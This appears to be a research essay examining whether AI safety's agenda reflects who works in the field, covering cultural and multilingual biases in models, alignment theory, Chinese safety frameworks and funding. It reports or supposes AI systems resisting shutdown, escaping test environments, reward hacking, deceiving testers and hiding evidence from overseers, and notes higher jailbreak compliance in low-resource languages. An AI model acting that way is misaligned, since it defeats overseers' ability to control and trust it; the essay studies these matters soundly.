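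To give annotators a choice of answers, developers usually have a model respond to the same prompt several times independently, with some randomness. On average, 15% of sets of four such answers included a traditional answer and 30% included a survival-oriented one. When Zhang and colleagues instead asked a model to write four answers together that would "represent diverse values", the figures rose to 60% and 53%.

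They then trained models on the prompts from PRISM to favour particular values. Models trained on answers produced in the usual way expressed those values little better than the originals did. Models trained on the more varied answers won about 70–90% of comparisons. GPT-4o acted as both annotator and judge, so the results show what a model can learn, not how satisfied real users would be. But they show that a developer could recruit annotators from every country and still learn little about their differences if all the answers were alike.

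### Comparing models with survey answers

Other researchers have asked models the same questions that pollsters ask people. In 2023 Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic built GlobalOpinionQA from two large international surveys. For each multiple-choice question, they compared the share of people in a country who chose each option with the probability that a model assigned to it. Their measure of similarity was:

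similarity = 1 − √(½ D(P, M) + ½ D(Q, M))

Here P is the country's set of answers, Q is the model's, and M is the average of the two. D measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For each option, it multiplies the first probability by the logarithm of its ratio to the second, and then adds up the results. The score is 1 when the country's and the model's answers are identical.

Suppose 85% of survey respondents in one country and 60% in another say religion is not important. If a model gives that answer a probability of 90%, its similarity score is 0.94 for the first country and 0.70 for the second (using logarithms to base 2). Averaging the scores over many questions shows which countries' answers are most like the model's.

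Durmus and colleagues tested a model whose answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Asking it to answer as someone from another country moved its answers towards that country's, but sometimes produced stereotypes. Translating the questions into another language didn't reliably make its answers resemble those of people who spoke that language.

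*Which Humans?* (2023), by Mohammad Atari and colleagues, found that the more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less its people's answers resembled those of OpenAI's GPT. The correlation was about −0.70, so cultural distance from the United States accounted for roughly half of the variation between countries.

However, these scores can depend heavily on how researchers ask the questions. Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2024) found that models tended to favour certain positions and labels, such as whichever answer was marked "A". If asked how important religion is, such a model would look religious if A meant "very important" and secular if the researcher reversed the options. When the team shuffled the options to remove this effect, the models' answers became close to random. A model that answers at random will also seem to agree most with populations whose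 opinions are evenly divided.

Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found similar problems in 2025. Changing the format of a question could change a model's apparent culture, and a model's agreement with a country on some issues didn't predict its agreement on others. Telling a model to adopt a culture's perspective had erratic effects. A single survey score is therefore poor evidence that a model "is American".

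Zhang and colleagues avoided some of these problems by studying models' responses to ordinary requests and repeating each test 20 times. Their results are better evidence of a shared default, but they used only 60 prompts, and a different choice of topics might have produced a different figure.

### Safety tests in other languages

A model can also be less safe in some languages than in others. In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach found that GPT-4 complied with less than 1% of a set of harmful requests in English but about 53% in Zulu. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4 several times, so these figures can't show how its current models behave.

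*The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong et al., 2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers from language-processing conferences and workshops between 2020 and 2024. It found that the gap in research attention between English and other languages was growing, and that even widely spoken languages received very little. Researchers usually studied other languages as part of a large multilingual comparison instead of examining one in depth. Many papers on English didn't state which language they had studied, as if the results would hold for any language.

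*All Languages Matter* (2023) found that training a model to be safe in English only partly improved its safety in other languages. The study tested four widely used models, and in one case a model gave a safe answer in English but an unsafe one in Chinese. Requests with no openly violent language were the hardest to handle safely, because the model needed common sense to see that someone could get hurt.

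Governments have begun to test models jointly in several languages. Singapore's AI safety institute led an exercise in which institutes from countries including Japan, Kenya, France and Britain tested two openly available models in ten languages, among them Swahili, Telugu, Farsi and Cantonese. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on subjects such as privacy and violent crime. The models' safeguards varied in strength by language and type of harm. The testers also found that automated judges were less reliable in some languages than in others, so a model could appear safer in one language because the judge missed more of its mistakes.

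Translating a test also doesn't add risks that the original left out. If an American test checked whether a model helps a landlord reject Black tenants, the Hindi version would still be about Black tenants. It wouldn't show whether the model helps a landlord in Jaipur guess an applicant's caste from his surname. To test for that, the test's writers would need to know that landlords might ask.

*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) adds that most multilingual tests only record whether a model refuses a request, so they miss conversations in which a model agrees with a dangerous belief, such as that a sick child needs prayer instead of medicine. When a model handles a language badly, testers may also mistake its garbled grammar for a safety failure.

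### Researchers' backgrounds, data and markets

These findings could have at least three causes. Developers may overlook other cultures because of their own backgrounds, they may lack text in some languages, or they may have little commercial reason to serve the people who speak them.

A shortage of text is the best explanation for weak safeguards in less common languages. In *The Language Barrier* (2024), researchers translated preference data into several languages and trained a model on it. The training reduced harmful answers in languages with plenty of text, but made little or no difference in languages with little text. If developers' neglect were the only problem, adding the missing safety data should have helped. *MPO* (2025) found similarly that three openly available models favoured safe answers over unsafe ones less strongly in languages with less text.

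Chinese writing is abundant online, so a shortage of text can't easily explain the unsafe answer in Chinese. OpenAI may have had less commercial reason to make the model safe in Chinese, because it doesn't offer ChatGPT in mainland China, or its staff may have been more comfortable testing it in English. The dominant languages of Qwen, one of the models in the *MPO* study, were English and Chinese. That fits all three explanations, because Qwen's maker, Alibaba, is a Chinese company with Chinese staff, text and customers.

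The models' shared values are harder to explain. Models can write traditional answers when asked for a range of values, so their training text apparently contains enough examples of them. But secular answers may be more common in that text, or companies may prefer answers that offend few paying customers. Casper and colleagues quote the view that AI systems embed the values of the few countries where they are developed. That could be true for any of these reasons, and none of the studies compared models built by people from different backgrounds using the same text and budget.

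| Finding | Cause that fits best | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Weak safeguards in languages with little text | Supply of data | Companies could pay people to produce more text |
| Unsafe answers in Chinese in 2023 | Markets or researchers' backgrounds | The published example is a single case |
| Secular, individualist answers by default | Unclear | Text, raters and customers may all favour them |
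| Public consultation open only to people who can read English | Markets or researchers' backgrounds | Translation also costs time and money |
| Tests that leave out local harms such as caste discrimination | Researchers' backgrounds | Testers may know of a harm but have no budget to test for it |

Researchers' backgrounds probably matter most when somebody has to think of a question, as with the landlord in Jaipur. Few AI safety organisations are based outside the United States and Britain, which makes it more likely that such questions go unasked. Researchers could measure this by giving teams in Jaipur and San Francisco the same budget to write safety tests in Hindi, then counting the real failures that each team found and the other missed.

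Hiring safety researchers from more varied backgrounds would do less to change preference data, because most annotators work for data-labelling companies and have no other connection to the field. Meta got most of its comparisons in languages other than English by paying annotators in five countries between $28 and $90 an hour. A company whose researchers all came from California could do the same if one of them thought of it and a manager approved the spending.

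## Whether technical alignment problems are culture-neutral

A researcher needs to know about caste to write safety tests for Hindi speakers, but may not need to know anything about India to make an AI system obey a shutdown order. Many alignment researchers think most of their work resembles the shutdown problem, and they tell critics that the field would face the same central problems wherever its members came from.

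### Problems defined without anyone's values

Instrumental convergence, the idea that power and survival are useful for almost any goal, is a good example of a technical problem that doesn't depend on culture. In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a robot built only to play chess would have reason to resist shutdown and acquire resources. A robot built to recite scripture would have the same reasons. Nick Bostrom generalised the point in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012), adding that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal.

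Suppose an AI system can either let its operators switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or disable the switch and choose among three others. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the best one for its goal, the system does better by disabling the switch three times out of four. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a far more general result of this kind, for ideal agents in environments with certain symmetries. But counts like this treat all goals as equally likely, while developers are trying to find a goal for which allowing the shutdown is the better choice.

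Other alignment problems can also be stated without specifying which values the system should have. The program that circled a lagoon to collect points would have done so whether its programmers were American or Korean. If a system earns more reward by looking honest than by being honest, it has an incentive to deceive whoever checks its work.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined alignment in a culture-neutral way. In "Clarifying 'AI alignment'" (2018), he called an AI system aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. A system that buys apples because it believes the operator likes them, when he prefers oranges, has made a mistake but is still aligned. This definition, known as intent alignment, leaves open what the operator ought to want, so a system that faithfully served a tyrant would count as aligned with him.

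### A score that misleads some people more than others

Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 answers to a question and shows the user the one scored highest by a model trained on human ratings. Each score is the answer's true value to the user plus an independent error. The value and the error each follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so a random answer is worth 0 on average.

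The scores then have a variance of 2, and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning answer scores about 4.6. True value accounts for half the variance in the scores, so on average only half of the winner's score is real, and the answer is worth about 2.3. The rest is luck, because an answer with a large positive error is more likely to win. For any error variance, the formula is:

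expected true value of the winner = 3.24 ÷ √(1 + error variance)

This calculation doesn't depend on culture. The winner would be worth half its score whether "true value" meant value to an atheist in Oslo or to a Muslim in Lagos.

But developers may measure some people's judgements much better than others'. Suppose few of the raters share a group's language or outlook, and the error variance for that group is 3:

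| | Well-measured group | Poorly measured group |
|---|---|---|
| Error variance | 1 | 3 |
| Winner's average score | 4.6 | 6.5 |
| Winner's average true value | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| True value of the winner if scores had no error | 3.2 | 3.2 |

A developer who looked only at the scores would conclude that the system served the poorly measured group better. Averaging three scores with independent errors would cut that group's error variance from 3 to 1 and close the gap. This works for any group, but the developer would have to pay for three times as many scores. Averaging would fail if all three scores depended on the same few raters, because it doesn't remove mistakes that the scores share.

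The example optimistically assumes that errors follow a normal distribution, in which extreme values are rare. If a few scores were far too high, the highest of a very large number of scores would probably be one of them, and the winning answer might be little better than a random one.

Now suppose the scores contain no error but measure the answers' value to a different group. If the two groups' values have a correlation of 0.5, the highest-scoring answer is worth 3.2 to the group the developer measured and 1.6 to the other. The poorly measured group also got 1.6 when the developer was trying to serve it. An engineer can reduce noise by collecting more ratings, but more ratings from the wrong group wouldn't help, and no amount of data will settle whose values the system should serve.

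### The same problem with different priorities and remedies

These examples support the claim that people everywhere can state technical alignment problems in the same terms. Critics of the field mostly dispute a different claim, that everyone has equal reason to put those problems first. Researchers who all came from California could describe every alignment problem correctly and still pay too little attention to other AI risks.

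People can agree that an AI risk exists but disagree about how much priority it deserves. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated Chinese think tank accepted that humans might lose control of very advanced AI, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority for governance because it seemed unlikely in the near term. Evidence could change that forecast. But two governments with the same forecast might still choose different priorities if one cared more about future generations or had more citizens about to lose their jobs.

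Solutions aren't neutral either, because people disagree about whom to trust with control. Anthropic has advocated putting independent monitors inside AI companies. China has not proposed this, and relies on duties for developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. If a ministry had a button that could halt any AI model, an official might consider that adequate oversight, but a journalist whose newspaper uses a model to investigate the ministry would see the button as a new danger.

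### Can the moral questions wait?

Some researchers hope that engineers can learn how to give an AI system any set of values while other people decide which values to give it. In "Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment" (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel of DeepMind argued that the two tasks affect each other, because a training method may suit some moral theories better than others. Reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise its total reward, so it fits moral theories based on maximising total good more easily than theories based on rights that no benefit can outweigh.

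For example, suppose a system gets 10 points for each life it saves and loses 1,000 for torturing someone. It will score higher by torturing one person whenever that saves at least 101 others. A larger penalty only raises the number of lives required. Engineers can forbid torture with a separate rule, so the method can still accommodate a morality based on rights, but they have to know that somebody wants the rule.

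Gabriel also distinguished between aligning AI with people's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. Suppose a man tells his AI assistant in January to block gambling sites even if he later asks it not to, then tells it in March to unblock them. An assistant that follows his latest instruction will unblock them, while one that serves his earlier intention or his interests may refuse. Christiano's definition depends on what the operator wants, so an engineer can't test whether the assistant is aligned until someone decides which of the man's wishes counts.

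Whether an act counts as deception can depend on custom. In some families, relatives expect a doctor to tell them about a terminal illness before telling the patient. A hospital's AI system that kept the diagnosis from the patient would be deceptive by one standard and considerate by another. But hardly any culture would excuse the system for also deleting its records so that the hospital couldn't discover what it had done. The division of labour therefore works best for failures that would frustrate almost any operator, such as disabling a shutdown switch or hiding evidence from engineers. It works badly when the system has to interpret what someone wants, or when several people with different wishes are in charge.

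A culturally neutral technique works for anyone who controls it. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the Chinese Communist Party's fear that AI could escape human control, including the Party's. Better methods for keeping a model obedient would help prevent that, but they would also help the Party make the model censor its users. An alignment researcher may reasonably think that preventing loss of control outweighs the harm of censorship, but this is a value judgement that she can't derive from the mathematics of alignment.

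### What China studies

China is a useful comparison because it has a large AI industry and a very different political system. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of advanced AI over the previous six months. Their subjects included making models forget dangerous knowledge, misuse of AI in biology and chemistry, and tests of whether models seek power. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) reports that more recent Chinese papers found AI agents putting task completion before safety and disguising misaligned actions as legitimate ones. A 2026 briefing in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covers how the Chinese company DeepSeek tries to reduce reward hacking by agents.

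*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) assessed models at the Shanghai AI Laboratory for five dangers: cyberattacks, persuasion, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. The list would be familiar to a researcher in London or San Francisco.

The government's list is much longer. TC260, the committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI, has published three versions of a non-binding safety framework. Version 2.0, from September 2025, covers nearly thirty risks. Sheehan and Singer report that these include terrorists learning how to make nuclear or biological weapons, criminals training malicious models on openly released ones, falling demand for labour, and loss of human control. The drafters suggested "circuit breakers" for extreme situations and wanted people to keep the final say over decisions.

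TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) adds more detail about misalignment, warning that a model may break rules to finish a task, take permissions and resources without authorisation, deceive the people testing it and hide its real abilities. The same chapter lists algorithmic discrimination among the risks inherent in the technology. Western researchers argue about the boundary between AI safety and AI ethics, but the framework shows that the subject can be organised in other ways.

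| Subject | In China | In Western AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | DeepSeek tries to reduce it in agents | One of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* |
| Deceiving testers | TC260 lists it and Liu and colleagues assess it | A recognised topic, though few conference papers cover it |
| Weapons of mass destruction | On the government's list since at least 2025 | In most leading companies' frameworks |
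| Discrimination | On the government's list beside technical faults | Mostly left to AI ethics |
| Politically sensitive content | The main reason for binding rules | Not among the dangers on which company frameworks converge |
| Export controls on AI chips | TC260 treats them as a safety risk | Some governance researchers see them as a remedy |

The last row shows the sharpest disagreement. TC260 classes some countries' export controls as a risk because they could cut off supplies of chips and software. An American who fears a race to build dangerous AI may support the same controls because they slow a competitor.

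The OhmyNews commentary *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* concludes that Americans worry about technology escaping human control, while China worries about it escaping the order of state and society. It Lists dangers that it says are missing from American documents, including threats to ideological security, cultural diversity and limits on carbon emissions. This contrast is too simple, because it compares a Chinese framework for all kinds of AI with debates in Congress about the most powerful models. American government guidance on generative AI also covers bias, misinformation and environmental costs.

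Still, China and Western countries disagree sharply about which political content is safe. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that key parts of the Chinese state's idea of safety are fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies. If a user asks what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989, an honest answer could fail a Chinese content test, while evading the question could fail a Western test of honesty. The two sets of testers could use the same technique to correct the model in opposite directions.

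### Agreement or borrowing

The overlap between the agendas is some evidence that the problems themselves are culture-neutral. But people can also agree because they have read the same papers, and there are signs of this. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* mentions a Chinese paper on "weak-to-strong deception", and its *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) mentions others on "superalignment". OpenAI had popularised the terms "weak-to-strong" and "superalignment" in 2023.

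TC260's drafters also relied on industry reports for their examples of unexpected behaviour. In one example, a model broke out of its test environment and into a real system to improve its score. This closely resembles the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents into the model repository Hugging Face.

Chinese institutions have sometimes followed foreign models openly. The China AI Safety and Development Association describes itself as a counterpart to the safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). An expert quoted by China Daily praised Framework 2.0 for "further aligning with international norms". Chinese institutions can also influence international work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI among its contributors.

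A hundred researchers who learned about deceptive AI from the same paper provide less evidence that it is a real risk than a hundred who identified it independently, though borrowing an idea doesn't make it false.

The behaviour of Chinese models is better evidence than lists of risks, because officials can copy a list without having seen the failures it describes. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that in August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a British government test environment. This shows that the failure isn't peculiar to American companies, but Chinese and American developers train their models by broadly similar methods, so it doesn't show that AI from every culture would behave this way.

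Chinese history offers an example from outside the alignment literature. During the Great Leap Forward of 1958, local officials under pressure to report record harvests claimed grain that did not exist. The state then took grain from the villages based on these figures, which worsened a terrible famine. Medieval tax collectors and modern sales managers have presumably also been misled by the people who report to them. These cases are good evidence that misleading measures and deceived overseers can arise in very different societies, but they provide little evidence about whether machines will seek power.

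Researchers could separate independent discovery from borrowing by checking dates and citations. A Chinese paper that described a failure before any Western paper did, in its own vocabulary, would be strong evidence of independent discovery. They could also track what makes the Chinese agenda change. Chinese researchers are more likely to be borrowing if they take up new topics a few months after those topics become popular among Western researchers, and are probably responding to evidence of their own if the new topics follow failures in Chinese products.

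A more convincing test would be to give the same AI agents to engineers in China, Nigeria, Brazil and the United States who have never read the alignment literature, and ask them to record everything that goes wrong. If the problems are neutral in content, reward hacking and deception should appear on all four lists. The engineers would then rank the failures by urgency. Brian Tse, Concordia AI's founder, told Outlook India that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ on "how risks are framed and prioritised". If the same is true across all four countries, the engineers would record similar failures but rank them differently.

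## Separating composition from funding, laboratory access and founders

If engineers in four countries ranked the same AI failures differently, the reason might be their employers rather than their nationality. The Americans might work for companies that sell AI models, and the Nigerians for universities that can't afford to train them. Statisticians call such a factor a confounder. It affects both who is in a field and what the field studies, so people can mistake its influence for an effect of the field's composition.

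The likeliest confounders in AI safety are the people who fund the field, the people who founded it, and the companies that control access to the most capable models:

```
     funders, founders and AI companies
          |                      |
          v                      v
 who is in the field  --?-->  what the field studies
```

A funder worried about misalignment might pay for both research on misalignment and a fellowship that attracts people with the same worry. The field's members and its agenda would then match even if who works in the field had no effect on what gets studied. Critics of the field's composition need to show that it has such an effect.

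### An invented example

Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers. Group A makes up 80% of them, and 5% of its members study topic X. Group B makes up the other 20%, and 15% of its members study X. Then 40 researchers from group A and 30 from group B study X, for a total of 7% of the field.

If the two groups were equal in size, the share studying X would depend on why group B's members choose it three times as often. They may care more about X, or they may mostly work at universities, which allow research on X, while group A's members mostly work at companies, which don't. In the second case, if the number of jobs of each kind stayed the same, many new recruits from group B would end up at companies and drop the topic.

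| Where the gap between the groups comes from | Share of the field studying X with equal numbers |
|---|---|
| Entirely from the person | 10% |
| Half from the person, half from the job | 8.5% |
| Entirely from the job | 7% |

The gain is the increase in group B's share of the field multiplied by the part of the gap due to the researchers themselves. Group B's share rises by 30 percentage points and the whole gap is 10 points, so the gain is 3 points if all of the gap is due to the researchers and 1.5 points if half is.

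Confounding can also hide an effect. If group B's members want to work on X even more than they do but can only get grants for other topics, the 10-point gap understates how much the groups' interests differ. The example also assumes that newcomers don't influence their colleagues, although men at newly coeducational universities apparently did change what they studied.

### Who pays for AI safety

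The best current figures on funding come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, which the crowdfunding site last updated on 1 November 2026. Its totals imply these shares:

| Funder | 2025 | Share | Expected in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | 72% | $1 billion | 54% |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0% | $250 million | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | 11% | $200 million | 11% |
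| Macroscopic | $30 million | 5% | $100 million | 5% |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | – | $100 million | 5% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | 6% | $64 million | 3% |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | 6% | $138 million | 7% |

These figures are rough because they include some money twice and leave out government programmes and AI companies' spending on their own research. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion seems to cover catastrophic risks in general, so the amount for AI may be smaller.

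The table understates how concentrated the money is. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz are the main donors behind Coefficient Giving, and Moskovitz also provided $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. Research organisations often draw on the same few sources. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists both funds, along with Schmidt Sciences, among the research group's main supporters in 2025. Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 alone.

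Calls for proposals can affect both the research agenda and who works in the field. Mercor, a company that connects experts with AI developers, announced a $5 million fund in September 2026 for work on topics such as misalignment, interpretability and AI systems that escape their test environments. Applicants must be based in the United States or Britain. If the fund led to more American and British research on misalignment, the increase would not show that Americans and Britons find the topic more interesting.

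Coefficient Giving's call for people to found new organisations automatically filters out proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. But funders' priorities differ. The GTR AI Safety Fund in Berlin lists concentration of power among its subjects and has no geographic focus, while the Astralis Foundation supports safety work in Asia, including China.

Many of the largest funders also look for grantees themselves. Manifund reports that Coefficient Giving, Longview and Macroscopic find most of their grants this way, and that the OpenAI Foundation has no application route for AI safety work. This probably favours people the grantmakers or their friends already know.

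Grantmakers are also members of the field, which makes the effects of funding and composition hard to separate. Coefficient Giving has 43 grant staff on teams focused on AI. Suppose none of them had lived under an authoritarian government, and they therefore overlooked surveillance. Comparing only researchers with equal funding would remove this effect of who works in the field from the results. The backgrounds of those 43 people may influence the research agenda more than the backgrounds of several hundred researchers.

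### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

The strongest evidence on whether money redirects scientists comes from medicine. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) sometimes holds grant competitions that set aside $2–3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these competitions to measure how willing scientists are to change research topics. Some scientists submitted equally good proposals but had different chances of winning because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. Comparing them separates the effect of a grant from the quality of the scientist who wins it.

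Scientists who won NIH grants for work on a topic the agency wanted studied published more than the applicants who lost, and their papers were closer to that topic, but both effects faded after four or five years. Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, estimates that a scientist would have to expect about $4 million in funding to change research direction by 30%, which is more than any of the NIH's common grants provides.

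Scientists mostly applied for funding to do the kind of work they already did. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity to a funding call affected applications roughly 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile. The amount of money on offer mattered much less than similarity. Targeted calls may still be worth their cost, since Myers found that they seemed to attract more productive scientists.

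If AI safety works the same way, a funder who wants more research on surveillance will mostly get it by attracting people who already study surveillance. Funding would then change the agenda mainly by changing who is in the field, so it would make little sense to ask whether funding or composition was responsible.

However, AI safety researchers can probably switch more easily than biologists with laboratories full of specialised equipment. The training organisation BlueDot Impact offers career transition grants that generally start at $20,000, which is 0.5% of Myers's $4 million. Applicants already want to move, so the comparison doesn't show how much it would cost to persuade a reluctant researcher.

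### Questions that outsiders can't study

By 2024 industry was producing 90% of notable AI models, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Someone who wants to study the most capable models therefore usually needs a company's permission, and how much they need depends on the question:

| Question | What a researcher needs | Who can study it |
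|---|---|---|
| Will a model explain how to make a weapon? | The ability to send it requests | Almost anyone with an account, within the company's rules |
| What happens inside a model when it deceives someone? | The model's internal numbers, or weights | Its developer, or anyone if the developer has released the weights |
| Which training methods make a model cheat? | Weights and a large computing budget | AI companies and a few well-funded groups |
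| Do users become dependent on a chatbot? | Records of conversations over months | Mostly the company |
| Could a president replace officials with obedient AI systems? | Laws, public records and interviews | Almost anyone |

The last row is relevant to the critics' standard example, concentrated power. Lack of access may explain why outsiders do little work on secret loyalties in the best models, but it can't explain why so few people studied the legal and political side before interest in the subject grew in 2025.

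*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared generative AI papers published by five AI companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. It classified 1,178 of the 9,439 papers as work on safety or reliability. Such work made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities', so the companies didn't neglect the subject as a whole.

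Their choice of topics differed more. Companies concentrated on training models to behave and testing them before release, while universities produced most of the influential work on bias. Universities published about 15 papers per 1,000 on misinformation, compared with 5 from companies. But on errors such as invented facts or faulty code, companies published 16 per 1,000 and universities 8, which fits the idea that companies study the faults that annoy their customers. On persuasion, flattery and addiction, both published only 4 or 5 per 1,000.

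Strauss and colleagues found these topics by searching titles and abstracts for keywords, and some of the counts are very small. They blame the gaps on commercial incentives and the companies' preoccupation with existential risk, but their data can't separate the two. Published papers also don't cover everything a company studies. Google DeepMind may be publishing less to protect its competitive position, and companies keep private the records of how their products behave in use. An outsider who wants to study chatbot dependence may choose another topic because she can't get the data.

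Access also varies by country, so its effects could be mistaken for effects of nationality. *Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026) examined 104,226 scientific papers that cited AI models. In the Global South, the share of these papers that relied on models available only through a company's online interface rose from 0.4% to 10.0% between 2018 and 2025, the highest of any group of countries. China's share was the lowest. Papers whose authors received computing credits from companies were also less likely to use models with public weights.

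These papers come from all the sciences, and Trišović and Sivaloganathan stress that they found associations, not causes. But a researcher in Nairobi who can only send requests to a model can't study its internals. If few Kenyans worked on interpretability, limited access might explain that better than their interests would. Some new support reinforces such differences in access. In October 2026 the chip maker Nvidia committed computing power worth $250 million to research on the safety and security of AI agents, all of it in Britain.

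Joining a company can also change what people work on, even if their beliefs stay the same. Around 2018, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind proposed several ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. According to *What just happened?*, they then worked mostly on training language models with human ratings, which also made the models better products. Several researchers who cared about alignment then joined a project to let a model browse the web, on the argument that it would be more honest if it could look things up. That project was a direct predecessor of ChatGPT.

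The essay's author now regards much of this work as a mistake. Other participants have defended it, and nobody knows what the same people would have studied at a university. Still, the account describes a shift in research agenda that didn't require the participants' gender, nationality or reading to change.

### Founders and the institutions they built

The economists Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin tested how much leading scientists affect what other people study. In "Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" (2019), they compared the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar fields whose leaders lived. After a death, the leader's collaborators published less in the field, while other scientists published about 8% more. The newcomers' papers drew on different earlier research and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

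This is good evidence that prominent people can keep others out of a subject, even unintentionally. The timing of an early death has little to do with where a field is heading, so the comparison comes close to an experiment. But these were established biomedical fields. Nobody seems to have tested whether outsiders moved into AI safety after Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024, and such a test would be hard because chatbots were bringing in newcomers anyway.

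Founders can also influence a field through the institutions they leave behind. In a 2024 ethnographic study, "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety", Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues looked at careers advice, online forums, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. They argued that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforced each other. A student might take careers advice from an effective altruist organisation, learn on a forum which problems people there consider important, and win a prize for an essay on one of them. A grantmaker who read the essay might then fund more work like it.

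When the same institutions choose both the people and the problems, the effects of the two choices are hard to separate. Ahmed and colleagues showed in detail how this could work, but they didn't compare AI safety with a field that had different founders, so their study can't show how different the agenda would otherwise have been. Most academic disciplines also train students in the problems their teachers consider important.

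The founders still help decide who gets money. Lightcone Commons, a funding platform launched in July 2026, expects to distribute about $45 million in its first round. Manifund lists fifteen evaluators for the platform, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the successor to the Singularity Institute. A related fund awards grants and prizes for research on corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. MIRI's researchers helped establish corrigibility as a research topic. However, the evaluators also include Richard Ngo, who has called for more work on concentrated power.

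The field's founders haven't kept control of its methods. MIRI specialised in the mathematical theory of agents. Silva found that this topic had almost vanished from safety papers at leading conferences by 2025, and MIRI turned from technical research to communications and policy in 2024. If there is a founder effect, it has probably lasted longer in the view that misalignment should come first than in the methods for studying it.

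### Designs that could isolate composition

Researchers could separate these influences by finding cases where one changes and the others don't.

A fellowship that ranks its applicants can help separate the effect of composition from those of funding and access. Applicants just above and just below the admission line should be very similar, so any later difference between them is probably due to the fellowship. If 15% of group B's applicants just below the line went on to study topic X, but only 8% of those just above it did, the fellowship would probably be drawing people away from X. If fellows from groups A and B still chose X at different rates when they had the same stipend, supervisors and computing budget, funding and access could not easily explain the difference.

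The main difficulty is small samples. If 5% of 100 fellows from one group and 15% of 100 from another studied a given risk, the margin of error on the difference would be about eight percentage points. This would be just small enough to detect the ten-point gap, but not a gap of five points. Small grant rounds have the same problem. In 2026 a new initiative called grantmaking.ai funded 33 of 581 applications. Its reviewers had endorsed 91, so at least 58 endorsed applications went unfunded. Those applicants could serve as a comparison group, but there are too few of them to divide by background.

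Another test is to follow researchers who change employers. If researchers from both groups drop topic X when they move from a university to a company, the job affects what they study. If members of group B keep studying it and members of group A don't, more of the gap comes from differences between the researchers themselves. Many people move because they already want to change topics, so moves they didn't choose are the best cases. For example, when OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, researchers who had shared an employer and a computing budget went to different organisations.

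Funders sometimes change while the researchers stay the same. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, its charitable fund collapsed too, so AI safety researchers lost grants for reasons unrelated to their topics. An economist could compare what they studied afterwards with the work of similar researchers who had other funders. The closure of the Long-Term Future Fund in August 2026 is a weaker test because its managers partly blamed the difficulty of making certain kinds of grants, including those close to policy.

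A more direct test of composition would change the people and keep everything else the same, as coeducation partly did. A fellowship could keep its supervisors and budget but recruit half of one year's fellows from countries it had never recruited from. If the supervisors' own projects changed over the next few years, that would be evidence that the new fellows had influenced the agenda.

Nobody seems to have published a study of AI safety that uses any of these designs. Myers's study of the NIH comes closest on funding, and Truffa and Wong's study of coeducation comes closest on composition, but both concern other fields. The organisations that could run such studies often keep their applicants' details private, and many don't track the people they reject.

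BlueDot may have the most useful records, since it had made 1,276 grants by November 2026. If a fifth of them went to group B, and the groups studied X at the rates in the invented example, the margin of error would be under five percentage points. The usable sample would be smaller, because some grants pay for events or biosecurity work and some people may have received more than one. BlueDot would also need to ask both recipients and rejected applicants what they were working on two years later.
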